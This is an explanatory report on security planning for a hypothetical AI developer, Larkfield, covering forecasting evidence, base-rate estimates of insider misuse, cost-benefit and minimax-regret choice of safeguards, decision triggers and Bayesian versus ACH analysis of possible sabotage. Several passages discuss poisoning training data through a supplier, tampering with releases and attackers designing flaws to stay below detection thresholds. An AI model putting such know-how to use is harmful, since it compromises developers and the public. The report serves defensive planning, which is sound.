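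Scenario planners reply that scenarios are meant to widen attention, not to estimate anything. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes the planners' view that there are too many possible futures to judge by anything except plausibility. Tversky and Kahneman themselves accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination. But the company has to compare scenarios when it sets a budget. If Larkfield spends ten times as much on the supplier scenario as on the licence scenario, it has made a judgement about how likely and costly each one is, even if nobody wrote it down.

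### What improves forecasts

The best evidence on improving such judgements comes from a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. IARPA, the agency behind TrojAI, had five university-based groups forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments that the winning group ran during the first two years. More than 2,000 volunteers took part in the first year. Over the two years, the group scored forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

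Forecasters tried to get a low Brier score, which measures the gap between their probabilities and what happened. Each possible outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. Somebody who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst score, and always answering 50 per cent to yes-or-no questions earns 0.5. Forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

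In the second year the average scores, on questions open for at least a month, were:

| Forecasters | First week | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were 60 people, about the top 2 per cent from the first year, whom the researchers put into teams together. The table can't show how much of their lead came from talent and how much from teamwork, but a lead due to luck alone would have faded in the second year.

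Probability training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from a base rate, which is how often that kind of event happens in comparable cases, and to average several estimates. In the first year it improved accuracy more than scenario training did, but scenario training still beat no training. The benefit from scenario training seems to conflict with Tetlock's earlier result. Scenario training probably helped because the trainers also warned people not to let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100 per cent.

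Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out, unless everyone makes the same ones. If the errors are unrelated, averaging ten equally good estimates removes 90 per cent of the error variance (the average squared error, if nobody leans consistently high or low). If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, it removes only 45 per cent. Averaging the estimates of ten Larkfield engineers who have read the same news story therefore helps much less than averaging ten unrelated estimates. But forecasters in teams beat those working alone, so Larkfield could have people write down their estimates separately, then exchange reasons and revise. Suppose six people put the chance of losing the licence this year at 2, 5, 5, 8, 10 and 30 per cent. The average is 10 per cent, and the planners should ask the person who said 30 what she knows.

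The tournament is less informative about rare events. Its questions covered events between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10 and 90 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Many of the events Larkfield fears are less likely than 10 per cent, and Brier scores are bad at distinguishing good forecasts of rare events from careless ones. If an event has a 3 per cent chance, a forecaster who correctly says 3 per cent scores 0.0582 on average, and one who always says zero scores 0.06. It would take about 500 such questions to distinguish the two reliably.

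Long-range questions are hard too. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), a Foreign Affairs article in which Tetlock is describing his own project, says that his best forecasters beat CIA analysts with access to secret information by 30 per cent, but that even they do little better than chance three to five years ahead. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) adds that accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise gave no advantage even at shorter range.

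### Turning a scenario into questions

Scoblic and Tetlock propose linking scenarios to forecasts with clusters of short-term questions. Planners keep their long-range scenario and ask what people would see in the next few months if the world were heading towards it. For a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, one of their questions was whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020. A rise in that forecast from 10 to 20 per cent would matter to the US Navy straight away, but shouldn't by itself decide what planners expect for 2050. They have more reason to change the plan if forecasts on several unrelated questions move in the same direction.

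Every question has to pass the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see the future would have to be able to answer it without asking what it meant. "Will the host country turn hostile?" fails. For the licence scenario, Larkfield could use these:

- Will the host country's communications ministry suspend or refuse to renew any data centre's licence before 30 June?
- Will its parliament pass a law before 30 September that gives the police access to data held by foreign companies?
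- Will at least two other foreign tenants publicly announce before 31 December that they are leaving the country?

The questions cover an official decision, a law and other companies' behaviour, so one misleading event is less likely to distort all three. The forecasts can also change before anything has happened, which gives Larkfield more time than waiting for the events would. But the questions don't specify how much each answer should matter, and it is easy to fill a cluster with questions that are simple to settle and give the company little information.

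Conditional trees, a method from the Forecasting Research Institute, can help planners choose which questions to forecast. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person which earlier events would greatly change that estimate, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much their extinction estimate would change if it did or didn't happen. A question scores well if its answer is likely to change the forecast a lot.

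A simplified version for Larkfield starts from a 10 per cent chance of losing the data centre within a year. The planners give the police-access law a 30 per cent chance of passing. They would raise their estimate to 24 per cent if it passed and lower it to 4 per cent if it didn't, so they expect learning the outcome to move the estimate by 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4 percentage points. The recall of an ambassador might raise the estimate to 60 per cent, but if it has only a 2 per cent chance of happening, the expected movement is about 2 points. Whether the law passes is therefore the better question to watch, although a recall would be more dramatic.

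Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were rated on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This is less impressive than it sounds, because eight people supplied the ratings and the platforms had not chosen their questions to be informative about extinction. The ratings also measure how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, and nobody can yet check whether those changes would make them more accurate. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the method labour-intensive.

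Writing forecasting questions may be starting to take less work. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), from the company FutureSearch, built a system of language-model agents that wrote 1,499 questions and settled them several months later. The system searches the web for answers, so it could settle Larkfield's question about the law but not one about an unreported break-in.

### An estimate from three cases

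Insider misuse suits a base rate because a few cases are public, but the planners have to decide what to count. Ding's theft from Google clearly belongs. The two unapproved changes to Grok could count as one case or two, and the recorder at OpenAI is still the subject of a criminal trial. Suppose their definition gives three publicly known cases in 20 company-years, such as five developers over four years.

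They estimate the yearly rate as (3 + 0.5)/20 = 0.175 cases per company. The added 0.5 is a standard correction for small counts that also keeps a count of zero from producing an estimate of zero. If cases arrive independently at a steady rate *r*, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻ʳ, which here is 16 per cent.

That treats every case as public. If only one in three is ever detected and becomes known, the rate is three times as high, 0.525 a year, and the chance of at least one case rises to 41 per cent. The known cases can't show whether one in three is right, so the planners should try other values. They should vary the count too:

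| Known cases in 20 company-years | All cases known | One in two | One in three | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 14% | 20% | 53% |
| 3 | 16% | 30% | 41% | 83% |
| 6 | 28% | 48% | 62% | 96% |

Even if every case were known, three cases are so few that chance alone would leave the rate very uncertain. A 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.40 cases a year, or a yearly chance of 4 to 33 per cent. Larkfield could reasonably report "somewhere between one in ten and one in two, most likely around a third". A figure of "41 per cent" would be far more precise than the evidence supports.

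The calculation also assumes that Larkfield resembles the developers in the count. If those developers averaged twice as many staff with sensitive access as Larkfield, and risk rises in proportion, Larkfield's rate would be 0.26 cases a year and its yearly chance of at least one case would be 23 per cent. Cases may also cluster within companies, as the two changes to Grok did, because a company with one weak control tends to have repeated cases. The same number of cases would then be spread across fewer companies, so a typical company would be less likely to have any.

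The 41 per cent covers any insider misuse, including theft of documents. If one case in ten involves the release system, the rate for those cases is 0.0525 a year, which gives a yearly chance of about 5 per cent. The night repair, with its lender from the gym and its stolen passport records, is only one version of such a case, so its probability must be lower. Starting from the broad class and working down keeps the details of the story from inflating the estimate. The weak point is the one-in-ten figure, because it is a guess.

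### When the adversary can hide and adapt

The share of cases that becomes known affects the estimate more than anything else in the table, and adversaries work to keep that share low. Larkfield can partly measure its own share by staging harmless incidents without warning the people on duty. If they notice four out of 12, the measured rate is a third, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 65 per cent. Professional spies would probably be harder to notice than the testers. Developers could also tell one another about unpublished cases in confidence, which would improve the count but still miss any cases nobody had found.

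A deeper problem is that adversaries react to the defence. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that methods designed for engineered systems don't in general carry over to terrorists, who, unlike failing equipment, research their options before choosing one. They add that if the attacker uses the defender's estimate, that estimate can be less accurate than a random guess.

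For example, suppose Larkfield gives the release system an 80 per cent chance of being the next target and the training data 20 per cent. It assigns its guards to the release system, and an attacker who learns this goes for the training data instead. Larkfield's Brier score is 1.28, whereas a forecast of 50 per cent for each target would have scored 0.5 (lower is better). Larkfield's forecast may have been right when it was made, but its decision to guard the release system changed the attacker's target.

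Specialists disagree about how well the usual method works against attackers who adapt. A committee of the US National Research Council objected, for this reason, to putting probabilities on terrorist attacks and to using event trees (diagrams of how one event may lead to others). Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) report this objection in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* but defend the traditional tools. According to Rios and Rios Insua, critics complain that such tools treat terrorists' actions much like random accidents.

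The critics are right about a fixed list of probabilities, but their argument depends on what the attacker can see and do. A foreign intelligence service can easily switch to another route, while the gang in the night-repair scenario can't, because its only way in is one indebted engineer. Larkfield can reduce the problem by making each forecast conditional on a defence. For instance, it could estimate the chance of an attack through the training data with and without assigned reviewers for releases, and should expect the chance to be higher with them. Nobody can eliminate the problem, because the attacker may find an option that isn't in the forecast.

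Secrecy also makes it hard to learn from mistakes. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that experts often give invalid probabilities when they lack background data or feedback on outcomes, and security staff often lack both. A developer can partly fix this by having one trusted person with access to the incident records check the forecasts against what happened and tell forecasters their scores. It can also score them on more common events, such as attempts to steal staff passwords, though skill at forecasting those may not carry over to espionage.

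*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests reciprocal scoring for questions whose answers nobody will ever learn. Top forecasters try to predict one another's judgements, which gives them a reason to think carefully without waiting for an outcome. However, forecasters who all overlook the same hidden attacker would score well, so Larkfield shouldn't treat agreement as a substitute for outcomes.

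A published forecast can help an attacker. If Larkfield announced that it saw little chance of an attack through its data supplier, hackers would learn that it wasn't watching that route. It can mostly avoid this by keeping questions about its own defences private, though it will then get fewer independent estimates and less outside criticism. Questions about the host country's laws and licences can stay public, because the answers reveal little about Larkfield. But its spending may still reveal the private forecasts. For example, if it advertises ten jobs checking releases and none checking training data, any attacker who reads the advertisements can tell roughly what it expects.

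## Choosing measures and decision rules in advance

Larkfield now has three scenarios and a rough idea of how likely each is. It still has to decide which measures are worth their cost and who will act if one of the scenarios begins.

### What a measure has to save

Suppose Larkfield could trace every training example it buys to a named writer at its supplier. The checks would cost $4 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a successful supplier attack from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. An attack would cost the company $200 million in repairs, compensation and lost contracts. The checks would therefore reduce the expected loss from $20 million a year to $12 million. That $8 million reduction is more than the checks cost, so they are worth buying.

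According to the general formula given by Nieman Watchdog, a journalism site, the benefit of a security measure is the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the loss it would cause and by the share of the risk that the measure removes (here 0.10 × $200 million × 0.4).

Larkfield can also work backwards from the cost. The checks cost $4 million a year, which is 2 per cent of the $200 million loss, so they break even if they cut the yearly chance of that loss by 2 percentage points. An engineer who can't tell whether the reduction would be 3 points or 5 may still be confident that it would be more than 2. RAND used a break-even analysis on an American rule about the documents travellers must show at land borders, because the data on the rule's benefits were too poor for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

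The 10 per cent is a guess. Suppose the true figure could be five times lower or five times higher, and that the checks stop 40 per cent of attacks in every case:

| Yearly chance without checks | With checks | Yearly saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | $1.6 million | −$2.4 million |
| 5% | 3% | $4 million | 0 |
| 10% | 6% | $8 million | $4 million |
| 50% | 30% | $40 million | $36 million |

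The planners need to agree only on whether the chance is above 5 per cent, not on an exact figure. Buying the checks wastes $2.4 million a year if the chance is 2 per cent, but going without them loses $36 million a year if it is 50 per cent. If those were the only two possibilities, the checks would be worth buying as long as the 50 per cent estimate had at least a 6 per cent chance of being right.

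Protective measures save less when attackers adapt. Mueller argues in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* that protection is sensible in only a limited number of cases, partly because terrorists can switch to an unprotected target. If half of the attacks blocked by the supplier checks succeed by another route, such as the release system, the saving falls to $4 million, which barely covers the cost of the checks.

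### Losses that fall on the public

The $200 million would be Larkfield's own loss. If criminals used the flaw to obtain passports, the public might lose another $1 billion, and Larkfield would pay little of it.

Suppose that, with the supplier checks in place, hiring outside engineers to test the model's code would cost $20 million a year and cut the chance of a successful attack from 6 per cent to 2 per cent. This would reduce expected losses by $8 million for Larkfield and $40 million for the public. A company looking only at its own accounts would decline. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that firms underinvest in resilience because the benefits are spread across society while the costs fall on the company that slows down or pays for standby capacity.

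The ministry could correct this by paying for the tests in its contract or by making Larkfield liable for more of the damage. Otherwise, Larkfield's planners can at least show the public loss to the board on a separate line and ask whether to pay for the tests anyway. Its lawyers may object, because a document showing that Larkfield estimated a $1 billion loss and rejected the remedy would look terrible in court.

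### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The break-even test still needs some agreement about probabilities. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, is for cases where people can't agree on them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual approach of making a forecast and choosing the best plan for it. That approach can leave people arguing about the forecast, or confident in a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong.

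Robust decision making starts with a plan. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. The planners then change the plan, or decide that fixing the weakness would cost too much, and repeat the process. They want a robust plan, one that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures even if it isn't the best in any.

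In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses Congress would cover afterwards. The two agencies had assumed Congress would cover none. With almost any other assumption, the guarantee saved money. Nobody could predict what a future Congress would do, but the agencies' conclusion clearly depended on an implausible guess about it.

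This account comes from the people who developed the method, and they chose which cases to describe. The method also needs a model that connects actions to consequences, which is easier to build for insurance than for espionage. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports no example of such computer modelling for AI. Larkfield can still do a small version of the modelling by hand.

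### Four measures and three scenarios

Larkfield is comparing four measures:

- reserve computing at home, for $20 million a year
- the supplier checks, for $4 million
- a reviewer on duty every night, for $4 million
- its previous model, kept ready to serve, for $10 million.

If Larkfield lost the data centre abroad, it could serve more customers with the previous model, which is smaller. The ministry could also switch to the previous model if somebody had altered the new one.

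With no measures, the licence scenario would cost $150 million, the supplier scenario $200 million and the night repair $90 million. The next table shows the cost of each measure plus the remaining loss, in millions of dollars. The supplier checks leave an average loss of $120 million because they stop the attack only 40 per cent of the time.

| Measure | Licence | Supplier | Night repair |
|---|---|---|---|
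| Reserve computing | 20 + 30 = 50 | 20 + 200 = 220 | 20 + 90 = 110 |
| Supplier checks | 4 + 150 = 154 | 4 + 120 = 124 | 4 + 90 = 94 |
| Night reviewer | 4 + 150 = 154 | 4 + 200 = 204 | 4 + 20 = 24 |
| Previous model | 10 + 80 = 90 | 10 + 130 = 140 | 10 + 50 = 60 |

The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice Larkfield could have made if it had known what was coming. In the licence scenario the lowest total is 50, so keeping the previous model ready has a regret of 90 − 50 = 40. The other regrets follow in the same way:

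| Measure | Licence | Supplier | Night repair | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve computing | 0 | 96 | 86 | 96 |
| Supplier checks | 104 | 0 | 70 | 104 |
| Night reviewer | 104 | 80 | 0 | 104 |
| Previous model | 40 | 16 | 36 | 40 |

The minimax regret rule selects the measure whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the previous model. That measure isn't the best in any scenario, but it is never more than $40 million worse than the best.

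The rule ignores how likely the scenarios are. If each had a 1 per cent chance a year, the previous model would save $1.8 million a year and cost $10 million. A planner could also distort the result by adding a far-fetched scenario with an enormous loss. Lempert and colleagues therefore suggest asking what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another. If the supplier scenario has a 10 per cent chance and the night repair 5 per cent, the previous model beats the supplier checks only if the chance of losing the licence is above about 7 per cent. Larkfield's planners put it at 10 per cent, so the choice is close.

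The result also depends on whether the ministry can work with the previous model. If that model were useless in every scenario, its largest regret would be $110 million, the highest of the four. The ministry could test this cheaply with a week's trial.

Larkfield should also include combinations of measures, because adding an option can change which one is best. The previous model and the supplier checks together would cost $14 million and leave an average loss of $78 million in the supplier scenario. The total of $92 million is the new lowest figure in that column, which raises the largest regret of the previous model alone to $48 million. The combination's largest regret is $44 million, so it is now the better choice, even though none of the original figures has changed.

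### Writing the rules

A plan can also become more robust if planners decide in advance when to change it. Lempert and colleagues tested a southern Californian water agency's 25-year plan in 200 simulated futures, and it cost too much in about 120 of them. They then kept the same first steps but added a rule that the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set threshold. With that rule, the plan cost too much in about 30 futures.

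A developer's rules have to work against people who may learn what the threshold is, which rainfall can't do. They also have to work when the person in charge is the suspect or the target. Each rule therefore needs an observable condition, a named decider, a deputy, an action, a time limit and a way to reverse it. Larkfield might adopt these:

| | Coercion | Covert interference | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
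| Condition | An official demands a change to the limits on use and names a date or penalty | A released model does something harmful that engineers can't explain within four hours | Somebody sends out a release without the assigned reviewer's approval |
| Decider | Chief executive | Head of security | Head of the insider-risk team |
| Deputy, if the decider is the suspect or the target | Chair of the board | Head of a research team with no part in releases | Outside auditor who reports to the board |
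| Action | Local staff offer nothing, lawyers send the prepared refusal, and engineers start moving customers to other sites | Freeze updates, move the ministry to the previous model and preserve the logs | Undo the release, suspend the person's access on full pay and search their past releases |
| Time limit | One day | One more hour | One hour, and a week for the search |
| Reversal | The full board can vote to change the limits, but the change takes effect after 60 days | Updates resume when two engineers from outside the release team sign an explanation | Access returns after ten working days unless the decider renews the suspension in writing |

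The conditions leave little to judgement. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, an economist's study of threats and promises, Schelling (1956) recommended tying a threat to visible acts instead of intentions, even if the dividing line has to be somewhat arbitrary. These rules do the same. Staff could disagree about whether a minister is hostile, but they can easily tell whether he named a date. The four-hour threshold is arbitrary, but it means a tired engineer doesn't have to decide when a fault has become suspicious.

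Schelling also noted that someone who fears retaliation for a large step can take several small ones, each of which seems too minor to provoke it. The small trial that Larkfield's local manager wants to offer the police could be the first such step, so the rule covers any change to the limits, however small.

Managers often dislike rules like these because, as Mengesha explains, fixed triggers reduce their discretion, and vagueness can be useful in bargaining with regulators and competitors. False alarms from an overly sensitive trigger make people stop trusting the rule and press for a weaker one, while a trigger that is too lax lets harm build up unnoticed. Before adopting a trigger, Larkfield can check how many times events in the past year would have set it off. If they would have done so 40 times, staff will soon learn to ignore the rule.

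Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish policies that set triggers and name the bodies that make decisions. These policies mostly concern dangerous model capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Mengesha finds that they focus on each company's own operations and are divided by type of hazard, so a developer can't assume that its published policy covers a threat from a government minister.

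### Binding commitments

Schelling's central idea was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

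Commitments can also protect people from extortion. Schelling observed that extortion fails against a victim who refuses to negotiate, is unavailable or has no power to give in. Banks put time locks on their vaults for this reason. Employers assign watchmen in random pairs, which makes them harder to bribe and protects them from threats.

An assigned reviewer would protect Larkfield's indebted engineer in the same way. Suppose the gang expects to sell the passport records for $1 million. If the engineer can release the file alone, with an 80 per cent chance of success, his help is worth $800,000 to the gang, more than the $60,000 it lends him. If a randomly assigned reviewer cuts the chance to 5 per cent, his help is worth only $50,000, less than the loan. But the gang has to know about the reviewer before it approaches the engineer, just as Schelling warned that being out of town doesn't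 help once the messenger has arrived with the threat.

The 60-day delay is meant to protect Larkfield's managers. The host country's minister set a deadline of 21 days, and nobody at Larkfield could give him what he wants by then. If he sets a longer deadline, Larkfield gains time to move its computing.

But Schelling also described how commitments go wrong. Two parties may each commit before hearing of the other's commitment, and end up in a stalemate that neither wanted. The minister, for example, might already have promised the police that they would get the model. Leaving a way out reduces this danger but weakens the commitment if the other side can see it. Mengesha gives a real example of a way out. Anthropic said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them.

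A commitment with no exceptions can turn out to be wrong. A court might order Larkfield to let the police use the model on one murder suspect's messages, and waiting 60 days would break the law. Larkfield's role-plays also suggested that narrower wording could settle a dispute with its home country's interior ministry. The board can approve that wording in advance and keep it private, so that negotiators can offer it without breaking the rule. But if the wording leaks, the ministry will treat it as the starting point and ask for more.

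An attacker can also trigger a rule on purpose. Hackers who had found a weakness in the previous model could make the new one misbehave so that Larkfield would move the ministry to the model they knew how to attack. Larkfield therefore has to keep repairing and testing the previous model, and this work is part of the $10 million cost.

A commitment may also move the pressure to somebody else. Schelling's seller could find the person who holds the bet and pay him to cancel it. If Larkfield's local manager can't make concessions, the minister may look for board members with business in his country.

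Larkfield would probably do best with stricter limits on individuals than on the company as a whole. An engineer never needs to release a repair alone if a reviewer is always on duty, so removing that power costs little beyond the reviewer's pay. The company may need to change its mind, so requiring a vote and a delay before any change makes more sense than a permanent promise.

The evidence that commitments work is mostly reasoning and examples, such as wage talks and tariff negotiations. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing his ideas confirmed during five years working on foreign-aid and military negotiations. The parties to those talks could see each other, but a gang may never learn about a commitment meant to deter it.

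### When measures conflict

Larkfield wants the gang and the minister to know that no single employee can give them what they want. But if hackers learn exactly what makes Larkfield freeze its updates, they can design a flaw that stays below the threshold. Larkfield can publish the limits on what its staff can do alone and keep its detection thresholds secret, but then outsiders can't tell whether the thresholds are any good.

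Mengesha proposes a registry to which developers would submit their "if-then" plans. A public authority would publish the scenarios, but only the authority and the relevant companies would see the responses. The authority's reviewers could notice, for instance, that two developers were counting on the same spare computing capacity. But foreign intelligence services would have a strong motive to steal a registry that held every developer's plans. Until the registry exists, Larkfield could let a few vetted reviewers read its rules on its premises, though they could not compare them with other companies' plans.

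Tight access controls slow research. Suppose Larkfield has 600 researchers who cost $500,000 a year each, and new approval steps take up two hours of their 40-hour week. That is 5 per cent of their time, or $15 million a year, nearly twice the cost of the supplier checks and the night reviewer combined. If only the 60 people who can change a release must follow the new steps, the cost falls to $1.5 million. The other 540 could still leak research secrets, so Larkfield has to decide how much it would pay to prevent that. Overly strict rules also tend to produce exceptions, and standing exceptions leave researchers less protected than the rules suggest.

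Central control makes a response faster, but it gives a great deal of power to one person, who may be under pressure or disloyal. One solution is to make stopping easier than restarting. Larkfield could let any one of three executives freeze updates but require two of them to lift the freeze. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being compromised in any year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 6 per cent, and that at least two are, about 0.1 per cent. A compromised executive could still freeze updates without good reason, but a delay usually does less damage than a tampered release.

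The 0.1 per cent figure holds only if the executives are independent of one another. If the chief executive is one of the three, the other two should therefore be people he can't dismiss.

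## Reading warning signs: accident, sabotage or false alarm

Larkfield's decision rules take effect when somebody does something they specify, such as sending out a release without approval. The first signs of trouble are usually vaguer. A training run gets worse overnight, an engineer copies files from a project he doesn't work on, or the company that runs the overseas data centre stops talking by phone and starts replying through its lawyers. Any of these could be the start of an attack, but they usually have an ordinary explanation.

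### What makes a sign diagnostic

A warning sign is diagnostic if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing it if something hostile is going on divided by the chance of seeing it if nothing is. With invented figures, Larkfield's list might look like this:

| Observation | Chance if hostile | Chance if innocent | Ratio |
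|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer works past midnight in launch week | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| The data centre's operator replies through lawyers | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| An engineer copies 300 files from another team's project | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Settings on a failing training run changed from the account of someone on leave | 40% | 2% | 20 |

An engineer working past midnight will look sinister to anyone who already suspects him, but if half the staff are there too, his late hours don't help investigators distinguish sabotage from an accident. Staff should agree before any incident how much more likely each warning sign is under sabotage than under an innocent explanation, because afterwards they will tend to remember the details that fit what they already suspect.

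When a sign is weak, Larkfield can often get a better one. For example, it could ask the data centre's operator to sign a routine two-year extension. The operator will probably stall if it expects to lose its licence, but will probably sign if it has merely hired a new law firm.

### One chance in six

The investigators can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a sign should change their beliefs. Under the rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

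Suppose errors jump on a Tuesday night during the post-training of the ministry's model. Going by Larkfield's records, bugs, including honest mistakes, cause 99 such jumps for every one caused by sabotage. According to the logs, the run's settings were changed that evening from the account of an engineer who is on leave. Such a change is 20 times more likely if the cause is sabotage than if it is a bug, so the odds of sabotage rise from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17 per cent.

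Two engineers could quietly check the run in a day, which would cost about $4,000. If undetected tampering would cost $1 million, a 17 per cent chance of it easily justifies the check. An accusation would still be unjustified, because it would be wrong at least five times out of six.

The prior odds of sabotage are partly a guess, since some past sabotage may have been mistaken for bugs. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the same evidence gives a 2 per cent probability of sabotage, and with odds of 1 to 19 it gives 51 per cent. The check is worth doing across that whole range, but even at the top of it an accusation would be wrong about half the time.

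Further evidence multiplies the odds again only if it adds information beyond the first sign. Suppose the settings changed back before morning, which is five times as likely under sabotage as otherwise. The odds of sabotage would rise to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50 per cent. But if a scheduled job under the engineer's name changed the settings and then reset them, one harmless cause produced both signs, and the reset is not further evidence of sabotage. The team should therefore ask about scheduled jobs before multiplying the odds again.

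### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Many analysts dislike putting numbers on guesses. Intelligence agencies more often teach them analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method that CIA veteran Richards Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He wanted it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

ACH has eight steps. Larkfield's team would first list the possible explanations, which here are a software bug, a colleague's mistake and sabotage. It would then list the evidence. In the third step, it would use a matrix to rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

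| Evidence | Software bug | Colleague's mistake | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors jumped overnight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Settings changed from an absent engineer's account | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Nobody has owned up to the change | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −1 | −2 | 0 |

In the fourth step, the team drops evidence that doesn't help it choose between the explanations, which removes the first row. In the fifth, it adds up only the negative ratings and treats the explanation with the least against it as the most likely. In the sixth, it checks whether the result depends on a few items. Here it does, because if scheduled jobs run under the engineer's name, the bug explanation loses its −1 and ties with sabotage. In the seventh, the team reports its conclusions, and in the eighth it lists future observations that would alter them, such as another change from the same account.

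Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has ranked sabotage as the most likely explanation on nearly the same evidence that gave sabotage a one-in-six probability under Bayes' rule. ACH has no step that accounts for how common each explanation was before the evidence came in, so a rare cause can rank first because nothing contradicts it.

ACH also ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of one hypothesis with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 and another with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second higher, although it has almost no support. The paper also criticises the lack of a clear definition of "consistent", which means two analysts can fill in the same cell for different reasons.

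### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls the method of that name (ACH) "surprisingly effective" and "proven". Mandel and colleagues tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. A randomly chosen half learned ACH in a half-day session and then had to use it, while the rest worked however they liked.

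The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent), 12 facts about the man, such as his age and languages, and how common each fact was in every tribe. If the clues are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives the tribe with 30 per cent of the population the highest probability, 46 per cent. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work.

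| | With ACH | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the likeliest tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Final answer matched the analyst's own working | 64% | 100% |

The differences in accuracy and in the totals were small enough to be chance. The differences in how analysts used population shares and in whether their answers matched their own working were too large for that, although only 16 analysts in the untrained group left enough working to check. ACH helped people judge which clues were informative, but this didn't make their answers better. The trained analysts' ratings correlated at 0.68 with a statistical measure of each clue's usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained analysts.

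Just five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only evidence inconsistent with a hypothesis. The experiment therefore tested ACH as people practise it after half a day of training. A company that taught the method to its security team would probably get similar results.

Other tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) had similar results. One, which used a case adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons and the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches, found no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to overweight evidence because of when it arrived. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) had 159 people with some training in the field assess a witness's credibility on behalf of the defence, the prosecution side or the court. Using ACH changed neither their ratings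 nor the evidence they chose to stress. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found that the ACH matrix did not reduce bias among 161 university students and staff, but that swapping its rows and columns, so that each hypothesis had a row, did.

### What defenders say, and what worked better

Some results favour ACH. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2006), Robert Folker of the US Air Force found that it had significant advantages over less formal approaches. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, by Lehner and Adelman, tested ACH on a more realistic problem than most studies use. By Dhami and colleagues' account, ACH reduced bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to start with. The study had only 24 participants.

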